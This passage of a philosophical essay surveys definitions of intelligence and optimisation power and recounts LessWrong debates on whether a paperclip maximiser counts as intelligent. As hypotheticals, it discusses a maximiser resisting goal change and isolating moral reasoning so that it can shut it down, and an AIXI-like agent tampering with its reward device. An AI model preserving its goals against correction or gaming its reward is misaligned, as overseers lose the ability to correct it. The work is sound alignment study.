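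The number also doesn't measure difficulty. A reader of Yudkowsky's next essays asked him to compare two tasks, each requiring a string of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all the digits must be the same. Only two strings qualify, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string must play as a pleasant song when read as a music file. Far more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, though writing a song is much harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky answered that printing zeros seems easy because we immediately see a short program that does it. The first task would be harder for someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they had passed. He thought impressiveness was a more complicated notion, to be explained partly in terms of optimisation. That is a fair defence of the measure, but it means that achieving a large number of bits may take no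 intelligence.

Finding the right ranking is harder than counting, because any outcome can look like a success under a suitable ranking. If 30 coin flips land in a jumbled order, a mind that wanted exactly that order would have exerted 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky's test is whether mentioning the mind shortens the description of what happened. It doesn't shorten the description of the coin flips, since stating what the mind wanted takes as long as listing them. The test does support treating the chess computer Deep Blue as an optimiser, because someone who knows only that it plays to win, and plays extremely well, can predict the results of many games without being able to predict the moves.

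If one gene variant displaces a second, the second displaces a third, and the third displaces the first, no ranking fits, and Yudkowsky says we can't interpret natural selection as optimising while it goes round this cycle. But changing choices don't always mean that no ranking fits. A reader pointed out that a prisoner who may choose food, water or a book every few hours would be foolish to pick the same thing each time.

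### What "efficient" and "cross-domain" exclude

In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, published on 28 October 2008, Yudkowsky distinguished intelligence from optimisation power by adding two conditions, that the optimisation be efficient and that it work across domains. He proposed "efficient cross-domain optimization" as the necessary and sufficient meaning of "intelligence".

The "cross-domain" condition excludes Deep Blue. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) had dismissed the machine because of how it worked, calling it brute force that "cannot be compared to cognition". By 2008, he accepted that Deep Blue was a powerful optimiser of chess positions, but objected that it could do nothing else. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a person can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. If the rules had let its opponent, Kasparov, win by any means, he could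 have knocked the computer off the table. That would have taken very little optimisation, but Deep Blue could neither foresee it nor prevent it.

The same condition excludes a pocket calculator and the gold-making wand, which makes gold whatever the problem is. But it leaves "domain" undefined, so one could count chess as a single domain or every chess opening as a separate one. Yudkowsky accepts that nothing can optimise in all possible universes. He describes the human domain as something like fairly simple processes in an orderly universe, which is broad but still a particular selection.

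Natural selection passes the breadth test. It can act on anything that affects how many descendants an animal leaves, through any chain of causes, and so it has produced wings, eyes, bees and beavers. Yudkowsky uses the word "efficient" to exclude it, or at least to rank it very low. Natural selection produces working designs through the lives and deaths of enormous numbers of animals, whereas an engineer can use one general principle to rule out a whole class of designs without building any of them. So although no engineer can yet build a butterfly, Yudkowsky calls evolution stupid by human standards.

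Yudkowsky first suggested measuring efficiency by dividing optimisation power by the resources used. The economist Robin Hanson objected that this makes little sense, and recommended asking how output changes as each input changes, as economists do with factories. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky conceded that the division was "handwaving". One mind might get 40 bits of optimisation from a trillion computing steps and another 80 bits from two trillion. The ratios are equal, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. He was willing to accept a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some pairs have no ranking.

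The division gives stranger results when the difference in resources is large. Suppose a phone finds a one-in-a-billion solution using one unit of energy, while a supercomputer finds a one-in-a-trillion solution using 1,000 units. The phone gets about 30 bits per unit and the supercomputer gets 0.04. Bits grow slowly because they are logarithms, so a larger machine will often have a worse ratio. A paperclip maximiser that turned a planet into computers might lower its score, even though it would become more dangerous. Yudkowsky allowed for this by saying that anyone interested in raw impact can talk about optimisation power directly.

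Efficiency also counts against Block's lookup table, which Legg and Hutter were content to call intelligent. The table is so vast that it achieves almost nothing per unit of storage. But it is extremely efficient if we count only the work of looking up a reply. Yudkowsky gets round this by also counting the optimisation that went into making a system, which would include the work of the programmers who worked out Aunt Bertha's replies. Language models raise the same problem on a realistic scale. They cover many subjects, but their efficiency depends on whether one counts only the energy used for a single reply or also the energy used in training.

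Yudkowsky chose the conditions in his definition of intelligence partly by looking at cases. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* says that a good definition should measure intelligence by degrees and should not be tied to human beings. Yudkowsky compares IQ to a test of flight based on the average pigeon, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers. A good definition should also give credit for creative shortcuts and allow comparisons between minds that want different things. The list ends with a pair of examples: something that can build a shell around a star to collect its energy should score very high, and something that couldn't build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted to, should not. He also says that he takes resources into account because otherwise natural selection might look as intelligent as humans. It is reasonable to test a definition this way, but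 the definition then can't serve as independent evidence that natural selection is stupid.

### Wealth and charisma

Hanson had also asked how optimisation power differs from wealth and power, since rich people also achieve unlikely things. The AI safety writer Luke Muehlhauser illustrated the problem in *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* (2011). With ten billion dollars from Bill Gates, he would become much better at achieving goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would say he had become more intelligent. Muehlhauser used this as a reason to divide optimisation power by the resources used.

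Dividing by resources used may work for money, which people spend, but it works less well for charisma. A forum note called *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* lists physical strength, attractiveness, charisma and friends in high places among the things that help people reach their goals without being part of their intelligence. Charming someone doesn't use up charisma, so it is hard to say how much of it a person has used.

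The note discusses general ways to distinguish intelligence from other advantages, such as money and charisma. One is to limit intelligence to "mental" abilities, but "mental" then needs a definition. Another is to give examples, such as learning, reasoning and remembering, which the note describes as useful but not fully satisfactory. The note instead proposes that intelligence helps an agent choose good plans as well as carry them out, while money and charisma mostly help with carrying them out. A billion dollars would help somebody pursue a misguided plan faster, but greater intelligence might lead them to drop it.

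This is an improvement, but it still requires us to know already which cases belong on which side. Charismatic people hear more from others, so they may plan better. If we say this doesn't count because it isn't the right kind of help, we are again comparing charisma with reasoning and remembering.

Another forum member replied that Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't have this problem. It scores a learning algorithm, which takes only its ability to learn and act into each new environment. A bank balance is part of the environment. This is correct about the mathematics, but the author answered that human strength, charisma and intelligence all depend on the same physical body, so it isn't obvious why only intelligence should belong to the agent. The formula assumes a boundary between agent and environment but doesn't specify where it lies for a human being.

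### Dropping the word

In 2011 Muehlhauser advised people to stop arguing about the word "intelligence". He took the idea from Taboo, a party game in which players must describe something without using the obvious words for it. Suppose two people argue about whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. If they give up the word "sound", one says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, the other says that nobody has an auditory experience, and they agree about both. Muehlhauser likewise told his readers to take "intelligence" to mean "efficient cross-domain optimisation" whenever he used it.

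The advice works well for the tree because the two people have nothing left to argue about once they say what they mean. With the paperclip maximiser, giving up the word helps people see that they disagree about whether a machine of such ability would go on making paperclips, but it doesn't settle who is right.

In MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), Muehlhauser defended using a definition he admitted was imprecise. He observed that people had worked on self-driving cars for decades without settling what counted as one. The lack of an exact definition doesn't seem to have held the engineers back. A car from 1955 could brake for obstacles, but somebody had to program each turn beforehand. A car that crossed the United States in 1995 steered itself for 98.2 per cent of the journey.

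The comparison helps up to a point. As Muehlhauser says in a note, the engineers had exact measures of progress, such as accident rates and how long a car could run without help. They could also agree on the clearest case, a car that takes people wherever they want to go without a driver. But people disagree about whether a paperclip maximiser is intelligent, even though it is supposed to lie at the far end of the scale.

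Muehlhauser also uses "optimisation power" more broadly than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky used it for the number of bits by which a particular outcome beats chance, while Muehlhauser means an agent's general ability to achieve goals in many environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition. Deep Blue's wins at chess score many bits on Yudkowsky's measure, but it has little optimisation power in Muehlhauser's sense because it only plays chess. Muehlhauser prefers to define intelligence by performance because performance determines whether a machine can replace human workers or improve itself. He says the definition doesn't need to cover consciousness because the word "conscious" already does.

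The most careful argument for changing the vocabulary is in Muehlhauser and Helm's *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012). They cite research by Neisser, Sternberg and others on what people associate with intelligence, and note that nearly all the associations are good. People tend to judge things by how they feel about them, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. Since people feel warmly towards intelligence, they expect an intelligent being to have other good qualities. Muehlhauser and Helm think experts do this too. For instance, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall had suggested that machines may be more moral than we are, citing as partial evidence that people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. That correlation may depend on human brains and societies, so it is weak evidence about a machine that has neither.

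Muehlhauser and Helm therefore write "machine superoptimizer" instead of "machine superintelligence". A superoptimiser that aims to maximise paperclips will be very good at making them in many environments. The description doesn't imply that it will be honest, that it will be modest enough to settle for a limited number of paperclips, or that a moral argument could persuade it to stop.

Strawson's complaint that a new concept changes the subject applies to anyone who treats a conclusion about superoptimisers as a conclusion about intelligence. Muehlhauser and Helm are right that "optimiser" doesn't imply honesty or open-mindedness, but it doesn't rule them out either. Someone who believes that great planning ability brings moral understanding can restate the belief as the claim that every sufficiently powerful optimiser would come to question its goals. Changing the word removes one bad reason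 for believing this, the pleasant associations of "intelligence", but it wouldn't weaken a better reason.

### When does a system have a goal?

All these definitions assume that we can tell what a system is trying to do. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, made the same assumption in his much-quoted definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. He did not think this settled everything, and *On the definition of intelligence* (2020) quotes his 2007 remark that we can't yet say in general which kinds of computation we want to call intelligent.

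The AI researcher Richard Sutton wrote approvingly of McCarthy's definition in *John McCarthy's Definition of Intelligence* (2020). Matuschak's *Rich Sutton - The Definition of Intelligence* summarises a 2016 piece in which Sutton asked how we know whether something has a goal. He took his answer from Dennett, who held that having a goal depends partly on the observer. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms at a certain temperature, while someone repairing it does better to think about its parts. For Sutton, a goal-seeking system is one that we understand more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

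Yudkowsky's test for optimisation is similar and has the same consequence. He acknowledged that a sufficiently powerful mind could predict a human being from the movements of the brain, without mentioning goals. This makes more sense if talk of goals is a tool for prediction that only some observers need than if having a goal is a fact about the person, who is the same whoever is observing.

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan wanted a firmer test for practical reasons. Programmers may train software to score well on some task without knowing that it has begun to pursue an aim of its own, one that happened to go with high scores during training. They would like to find this out before they release it. Since they have the program's code, they can in principle calculate everything it will do, so a test based on what is useful for prediction fails just when they need it.

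In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), Filan also gave two counterexamples to definitions based on outcomes alone. A cap keeps water in a bottle much more reliably than no cap, or a cap with a hole in it. By that standard it optimises for water in the bottle, but it is only a rigid object that somebody else designed. This example doesn't count against Yudkowsky's version, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than any talk of aims. Filan's other example, his own liver, is harder to answer. The liver is complicated, he would die and earn no money without it, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer. Yet it would be wrong to say that it is optimising his bank balance.

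Readers suggested several repairs, including a requirement that a system sense the state of something, have at least two possible responses, and connect the two in a way that tends to improve the result. This would rule out the cap, because it senses nothing, and would stop the liver from counting as an optimiser of bank balances, because it senses blood but not bank balances. Filan wanted a definition that refers to a system's internal workings, and in a later review of the essay he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

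Alex Flint tried a different approach in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He asks whether a physical system moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and whether it still gets there after a disturbance. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. If somebody changes the guess while the program is running, it still arrives at the same answer. Most software would crash or give a wrong result after a similar change. A building crew also recovers from disturbances: if somebody removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back in the morning.

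A capped bottle doesn't qualify, because spilled water doesn't return to it. Natural selection often does, as when a population that has lost a useful trait evolves it again. But a ball in a valley also qualifies, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the slopes. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier will stop the ball, but a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over, so the valley with the robot in it can withstand more kinds of disturbance. *Defining optimization* discusses the same difficulty and also appeals to examples, observing that people care about optimisation because it is unusual or impressive, which very simple systems of this kind are not.

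Flint also distinguishes systems by how easily their target can be replaced. Altering a few places in a robot's memory might make it carry a vase to another room using all the same skills, but giving a tree leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells. If a paperclip maximiser stores its goal separately, as the robot does, a small edit would turn it into a staple maximiser. Whether highly capable machines will be like the robot or the tree depends on how people build and train them.

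### Measuring goal-directedness in 2025 and 2026

Recent formal work has made the question more exact, but the answer still depends on the observer. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that anything with outputs can be described as pursuing a goal. A rock, for example, might have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Ruling out such goals requires a further principle, and Dennett's test of usefulness is one candidate. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It finds that an existing formal measure gives odd results in some cases and is impossible to calculate in others. It argues that such a score measures only how well a model fits a system.

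Other researchers avoid the problem by choosing the goal themselves. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) gives a language model a task and asks how fully the model uses the abilities it has. The measure compares three levels of performance:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance)

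Suppose random choices would earn 10 points, and a model earns 40 when it could earn 50 by making full use of its abilities. It has gained 30 of the 40 points available above the random score, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A weaker model that could earn at most 20 points, and does, scores 1. The measure therefore separates ability from effort, which optimisation power combines. It doesn't show whether a model has goals that nobody gave it, which was Filan's worry.

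The distinction helps in reading *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tested how well a language model found its way to a goal on grids of different sizes by comparing each move with the best one available. As the grids grew larger and had more obstacles, the model's choices became less certain and further from the best. Its behaviour was also less stable when it was far from the goal. These figures alone don't show whether the model was trying less hard or found the larger grids too difficult.

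*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some support to Filan's hope of connecting behaviour with internal workings. It defines an agent as a system that achieves goals up to a certain complexity, with a failure rate within a fixed margin of the best possible agent's, and argues that any such agent must contain a model of its environment. If the argument is right, defining intelligence as success at a wide range of goals also implies an internal condition, though that condition concerns knowledge of the world and not the ability to question goals.

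Some tests use criteria first developed for people. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to assess AI agents, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, who drew their criteria from philosophy and from American court cases about intent. They look for purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and they intend the grades to guide decisions about risk. On the scale for purpose, a system that merely reacts gets 0. One that can state its goal but is easy to redirect gets 1, and one that keeps to its goal within a single conversation or over a short period gets 2. A paperclip maximiser would score very high on this scale, partly because nobody could persuade it to stop making paperclips.

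## The dispute over whether a paperclip maximiser is intelligent, 2012 to 2016

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that a machine like the paperclip maximiser is possible. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, on the other. According to the thesis, almost every point on the graph is a possible agent. A machine could be as intelligent as you like and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

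### Intelligence as efficiency

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. Some philosophers think rationality requires more than this. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent, because he could still be excellent at arranging for his pains to fall on Tuesdays.

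Bostrom treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, he argues, an agent could plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand them, or could have another desire strong enough to override them. The thesis fits well with David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong.

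Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis and suggests that "efficiency" would be a better word than "intelligence", which has too many connotations. For Armstrong, an AI is an algorithm that can achieve goals in varied and general situations, whether or not its inner process matches anybody's idea of intelligence. A superhuman AI would beat the best human at almost everything, including research, writing novels and running companies.

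Under these definitions, an effective paperclip maximiser is intelligent whatever its goal. If it does better science than any human and outmanoeuvres every government, it is superhuman. But a definition can't show that such a machine is possible, just as defining a perpetual motion machine doesn't show that anyone could build one. Bostrom and Armstrong still have to argue that one machine could have all these abilities and no goal except making paperclips.

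In *General purpose intelligence*, a draft of his paper posted on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong points out that the choice of words can make this seem more or less likely. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He also repeats a question from an online commenter, who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. These are good reasons to distrust the first wording, but the second has connotations too, because "algorithm" may remind people of a program that sorts lists. Another commenter, TheAncientGeek, responded to the chess question by asking how good the computer would have to be before it started killing people or making paperclips. Both questions rely on a chess computer, which is a poor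 guide to a machine with general abilities.

### "Not truly intelligent"

The question about chess came from *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*, a LessWrong discussion that Armstrong started while planning the paper. Another commenter there described a recurring conversation in which the other person says that a smart AI must be able to tell right from wrong, since humans can. The commenter then asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and imagine a machine that looks at every possible action and mechanically chooses the one that leads to the most paperclips. With enough computing power and knowledge, the machine might turn the world into a paperclip factory.

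The other person would object that such a machine wasn't truly intelligent. The commenter would reply that definitions don't matter, because if people ever build the machine, "we're all screwed". The other person would then concede that the machine was dangerous, though unintelligent. The commenter added that this was the kind of machine they had meant by "superintelligent".

As Yudkowsky had also argued, calling the machine unintelligent wouldn't help its victims. But the other person conceded too easily. They had begun by predicting that a machine able to understand the world would also understand right and wrong and act accordingly. The commenter's description simply assumes that this prediction is false, because the machine it describes knows enough to conquer the world and has no interest in morality. TheAncientGeek also asked why people worried about unintelligent but very efficient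 machines would take that worry to AI researchers, who are generally not trying to build them.

Several readers suggested replacing the word. Matt_Simpson proposed "outcome pump" and Paul Crowley "a really powerful optimization process". A critic complained that the second name assumes what its users have to prove, and compared it to trying to show that the Moon is made of cheese by renaming it the Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball. Another participant talked about optimisers because they were confident that every intelligence is an optimiser but not that every optimiser is an intelligence, and because much of what they wanted to say applied to optimisers in general. That use of "optimiser" seems harmless, since it doesn't imply that future AIs will resemble paperclip maximisers.

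The same participant had also described a process that changes its environment to achieve a predetermined result more effectively. A critic objected that this fits the machine people fear but hardly anything that people normally call intelligent. Humanity has not been working towards a result that the ancient Egyptians chose. Few individuals live that way either, and evolution has no predetermined result. A program that designs aircraft wings improves a wing inside a simulator without changing its own surroundings. The participant answered that they had never offered the phrase as a definition of intelligence. The objection therefore doesn't refute them, but it is a good reason not to extend conclusions about this narrow class of machines to intelligent machines in general.

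The critic also showed why the size of a machine's effects is a bad measure of its intelligence. If two agents have the same goals, including disturbing the world as little as possible, the more intelligent one will find better ways to avoid disturbing it, and so will change less.

### The gold-making wand

In 2016 a LessWrong discussion of Google DeepMind's progress turned into an argument about the gold-making wand. A participant who rejected the definition of intelligence as optimisation power argued as follows:

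1. The wand turns any solid object it touches into gold, in every environment, and nothing can prevent it.
2. The wand therefore has a great deal of optimisation power.
3. The wand is plainly not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not the same as optimisation power.

Nobody in the discussion seriously claimed that the wand was intelligent. One reader instead denied that it optimises, comparing it to a supernova, which is powerful enough to vaporise planets but doesn't optimise anything. The critic answered that a supernova has different results in different situations, while the wand always produces gold.

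The critic's answer fits Armstrong's informal test, under which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If a machine ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, for example, ice cream is among its goals. But the wand passes this test only if somebody keeps touching things with it. If it is left in a drawer, it makes no gold, whereas a paperclip maximiser left there would try to get out. The critic could answer this by imagining a stronger wand that fills the universe with gold from any starting position, like the outcome-forcing device in Yudkowsky's unfinished story. Most people would presumably still say that this wand wasn't intelligent, because nothing in it works out how to get the gold. The argument therefore succeeds against any definition that mentions only how reliably a thing brings about one result.

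It doesn't refute definitions that also require breadth, such as Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" condition. A defender of the optimisation view made this reply, saying that the wand can do only one thing, while an intelligent system can optimise an arbitrary goal. Humans play Go and design rockets. The defender also counted evolution as intelligent, though very stupid, and left out animals and single-purpose programs. The critic replied with a second argument:

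1. Something that is limited to one result is not generally intelligent.
2. The wand is limited to making gold.
3. The paperclip maximiser is limited to making paperclips.
4. So neither of them is generally intelligent.

The trouble is that a thing can be limited in its means or in its goals. An agent is general in its means if it can learn a language, design a machine or win an election whenever that would help. It is general in its goals if it can take up many different final goals. The seven cases come out like this:

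| Case | Many means? | Many final goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult human | Yes | Yes |
| Pocket calculator | No | No |
| Lookup table | It can describe them, but its programmers found them | It can discuss any goal, but pursues none |
| Gold-making wand | No | No |
| Natural selection | Yes, by trial and error | No, only reproductive success |
| Paperclip maximiser | Yes, if it is as described | No |
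| Current language model | Yes | It takes up whatever task a user sets, though these may not be final goals |

The defender had defined intelligence in terms of goals, so a maximiser that could never change its goal would not qualify. The defender first answered that someone could reprogram the maximiser to value something else, while the wand can only make gold. The critic replied that this would be a different program. That is fair, though the possibility of reprogramming suggests that the same planning ability could serve many goals. The defender then said that even a maximiser with an unchangeable goal was clearly intelligent, because it could solve problems, speak and design machines whenever this led to more paperclips. The defender was now defining intelligence in terms of means, and the critic objected that this assumed what the defender needed to prove.

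If the dispute is about what to call a machine with these abilities, the defender can include the abilities in the description, just as Block could describe tapes that nobody will ever record. Doing so begs the question if the dispute is about whether a machine with a single goal could have such abilities.

The critic made the opposite mistake. They expected that nothing with a single goal would be able to speak or solve problems, and used the wand as their model. A simpler explanation for the wand's lack of these abilities is that it can't learn or compare plans. Giving it a second goal, so that it made gold on weekdays and silver at weekends, would not make it any cleverer.

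The critic also said that natural selection is intelligent only in a metaphorical sense, so a definition that includes it doesn't match what people mean by the word. The defender conceded that natural selection is not an agent and doesn't observe or model the world, but thought this unimportant because we care about the ability to solve problems and design technology. The critic answered that usefulness has no bearing on whether something is intelligent.

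The critic's answer is correct as a claim about the everyday word "intelligence", but it has less force against someone who, like Carnap, is choosing a concept for a purpose. The defender claimed that evolution can find good designs for arbitrary goals, but this is true only when a programmer supplies the goals. Evolution in nature has only one goal, so a definition that counts natural selection as intelligent can't exclude the maximiser for having a single goal.

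### Does an intelligent being have to be able to change its goals?

The critic proposed that intelligence is the ability to engage in abstract thought, which they described as recognising patterns in patterns. People notice that certain things are red and others orange, then that some colours are "warm" and others "cool", and then that colour and sound have something in common. The defender found this vague and said it only replaced the problem of defining intelligence with that of defining abstract thought. From this definition the critic drew a necessary condition that the maximiser fails. Their reasoning went roughly like this:

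1. An intelligent being can form abstract concepts, including the concept of a goal.
2. If it understands what a goal is, it can see that nothing forces it to pursue one particular goal.
3. If it can see this, it can take up other goals.
4. The paperclip maximiser can't take up other goals.
5. So the paperclip maximiser is not intelligent.

The first step is reasonable for a machine that outmanoeuvres governments, since it would have to understand that their goals differ from its own. One reader objected that a system can have goals without being aware of them, as most people do most of the time, and that some possible designs would behave intelligently without ever thinking about their goals. That may be true of many tasks, but it is hard to see how a machine could negotiate or deceive without the concept of a goal. In any case, the defender readily accepted that the maximiser understands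 what a goal is, but held that it cares only about paperclips.

The second step is ambiguous. The machine could recognise that no rule of logic requires anyone to want paperclips, but its construction might still make it want them, just as a biologist who fully understands hunger still gets hungry.

The third step is the weakest, because understanding a goal is different from being able to adopt it. The critic said that doing everything for the sake of one thing is the behaviour of "an idiotic fanatic". Asked how a being without a fixed goal would decide what to do, the critic answered that it might do something because a person it trusted said it was good, without knowing what it was for. People sometimes act like this, which shows that a being can act without one fixed goal, but not that having one rules out intelligence.

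Another LessWrong commenter also appealed to trust. The commenter argued that an intelligent machine must be able to hold a conversation, so it would understand someone who said that it would be good for it to stop making paperclips. If that person had already made 100 billion statements, and all of them had proved almost certainly true, the machine should believe this one too, and stop. The commenter admitted that the machine might instead call the claim absurd, on the grounds that nothing is good for it except making paperclips. The machine could also believe the claim without changing its goal. It would stop if "good" meant that stopping now would lead to more paperclips later, but if "good" meant anything else, it might accept that stopping was good and not care.

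Bostrom also argues that a paperclip maximiser has a reason to resist changing its goal. If it stopped wanting paperclips, there would probably be fewer of them, which is bad by its present standards. He does describe cases where an agent would deliberately change a final goal. It might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others could trust it, or it might already want to become the kind of agent that values compassion.

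In the discussion that Armstrong started, Armok_GoB imagined a maximiser deciding never to think about morality, in case doing so made it stop wanting paperclips. TheAncientGeek replied that an agent can't know in advance how thinking about a subject will change it, so it must either give up improving itself or accept the risk. Armok_GoB answered that the maximiser could explore moral arguments in an isolated part of itself and shut that part down if its values began to shift. This might work for a machine that already understands the danger to its goal. A younger machine might encounter a persuasive argument before it understood that danger, though Armok_GoB thought this unlikely.

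### Knowing what somebody meant

Some people think a machine that turned the world into paperclips would be stupid, since nobody could have wanted that. Armstrong's post *The idiot savant AI isn't an idiot* answers someone who had argued that an AI with goals its programmers didn't intend would be faulty and therefore harmless. Armstrong imagines owning a paperclip factory and casually telling the foreman to improve efficiency. The foreman plans to take over the country, devote its economy to paperclips and invade the neighbours for their iron mines. Armstrong would conclude that the foreman was an idiot and no threat to anyone. An AI that made the same plan, however, might know exactly what the owner had meant. It would be following its program, which need not include doing what the owner meant.

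The plan suggests that the foreman is stupid because we assume he wants roughly what other foremen want, such as keeping his job and staying out of prison. We can't assume this about the machine. XiXiDu, another participant in the orthogonality discussion, offered a different comparison, to a decorator who follows a client's unstated wishes. BlazeOrangeDeer replied that decorators do this because they want money, a good reputation or happy clients, and that merely knowing the wishes wouldn't be enough. XiXiDu then imagined a rich decorator who cared only about being a good decorator, and who would still follow the unstated terms of a contract because that is part of good decorating. BlazeOrangeDeer answered that an AI whose main goal was to serve human interests would already be friendly, and that the hard part is giving it that goal. The example of the rich decorator in fact supports Armstrong,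 since this decorator's goal happens to include satisfying the client.

XiXiDu also asked why anyone would build a machine that took its goals so literally. In reply, roystgnr pointed out that people had set out to write web browsers and email programs and had sometimes produced software that took over the whole computer. A reader of Armstrong's post illustrated how much the programmers would have to get right by noting that someone who asks for chocolate also means that nobody should kill for it, spend a fortune on it or drop something more important to fetch it. Current language models usually recognise limits like these without anyone listing them. This is progress on understanding, but Armstrong argued that a machine can understand what we mean and still not be trying to do it.

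### Arguments that a single-minded machine could exist

Armstrong admits that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, and sets aside two kinds of goals. One kind refers to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient. The other is too complicated to use, such as a goal that would take five planets' worth of material to write down. For the rest, Armstrong argues roughly as follows:

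1. Any goal that can be measured can be turned into a reward signal.
2. AIXI is extremely good at maximising any reward signal, but nobody can build it.
3. Imagine that an agent like AIXI has some goal G, and that its task is to design a machine that could exist in our world and would achieve G.
4. If it can succeed, such a machine can exist, even though its designer can't.

Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore name a goal for which even this designer would fail. They must also hold that a human society would fail even with a million years, vast resources and a strong motive. The motive might be a threat from a powerful being, one that always tells the truth, to destroy everyone unless they designed the machine. The being could also promise never to use the design, so that they had no moral reason to refuse.

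The last step begins with "if", so the argument doesn't prove that the designer would succeed. Doubters still have to explain why the designer would fail, which is hard to do for paperclips. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, imagines an alien that pays us a million dollars in new wealth for every paperclip. We would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. A commenter called gRR had made a similar point with a computer game whose players earn real money for each paperclip they collect.

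The alien and game examples show that planning to make paperclips takes only ordinary planning ability. But the people in both examples want money, and they have other concerns that could interfere. gRR later conceded that players would stop if the characters they were harming became enough like real people. Armstrong's draft points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, but this example has the same problem. The person's final goal is to avoid being shot, so they would overpower the gunman if they could. The draft suggests building the worker and the gunman into a single AI, but then the AI pursues the gunman's goal only while the gunman stays in control.

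AIXI is a better example because it has a single goal. In 2016 the defender of the optimisation view pointed to AIXItl, the version with limits on its computing, which could in theory receive its reward from a device that recognises paperclips. It would speak, or solve any problem within its reach, whenever it predicted that this would bring more reward. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a single goal rules out a wide range of means. However, the machine in the example maximises reward, and it might do so by tampering with the device instead of making paperclips.

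Dmytry had raised this difficulty in the earlier discussion, suggesting that an AI might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and announce that there were infinitely many. cousin_it replied with a different design. The program contains a description of the world, searches for an action that would lead to many real paperclips according to that description, takes the action and halts. Changing its own records wouldn't help, because the description distinguishes paperclips from records of them. Dmytry thought this might work in a narrow program whose makers had written the description by hand, but doubted it would work in a machine that had to learn about the world for itself, and the two didn't reach agreement.

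The critic in the 2016 exchange granted that a single-minded machine was possible in principle, but thought that nobody would build one. The critic expected people to make AI by getting machines to understand language, and expected machines that grew up among humans to have vague goals that changed from day to day. The defender replied that any system trained by reward could have the same problems as AIXI, however efficient it became. The critic was largely right about the method, since companies built today's most capable systems by training them on language. Those systems take up new tasks whenever somebody asks, but we can't infer from this whether training has also given them aims that stay the same from one task to the next.

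According to a footnote, Bostrom's thesis concerns what is logically possible, not what would be easy to build, so it does not contradict the critic's forecast. Wei Dai, another commenter, likewise thought an AI's possible motives would depend on how people made it. For instance, a digital copy of a human brain would start with human motives. One writer on brain-like learning machines thought the goal "maximise paperclips" would be quite hard to train into such a machine, and so was unlikely to arise by accident. The writer thought a simpler goal, such as acquiring as much knowledge as possible, would be easier to produce and probably just as dangerous. The critic could therefore be right about paperclips but wrong that we are safe.

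Yudkowsky also describes a stronger form of the orthogonality thesis, in which making an intelligent agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, disputes this, arguing that when agents compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open will tend to win. It doesn't predict that the winners will be friendly to humans, so it gives little support to the hope that intelligence brings goodness.

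*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a different complaint, that people defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals can go together, then argue as if we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. Müller and Cannon make a related charge about the word "intelligence". Armstrong is more careful and only warns AI designers that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The arguments above support that warning but don't show how likely bad goals are.

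### "Intelligence", "magic" and "fast"

XiXiDu had a more basic objection to how people on LessWrong used the word "intelligence". In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu asks readers to replace it with "magic" in sentences such as "superhuman intelligence is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators". XiXiDu thinks the new sentence is just as informative as the old one, because neither explains how the machine would do it.

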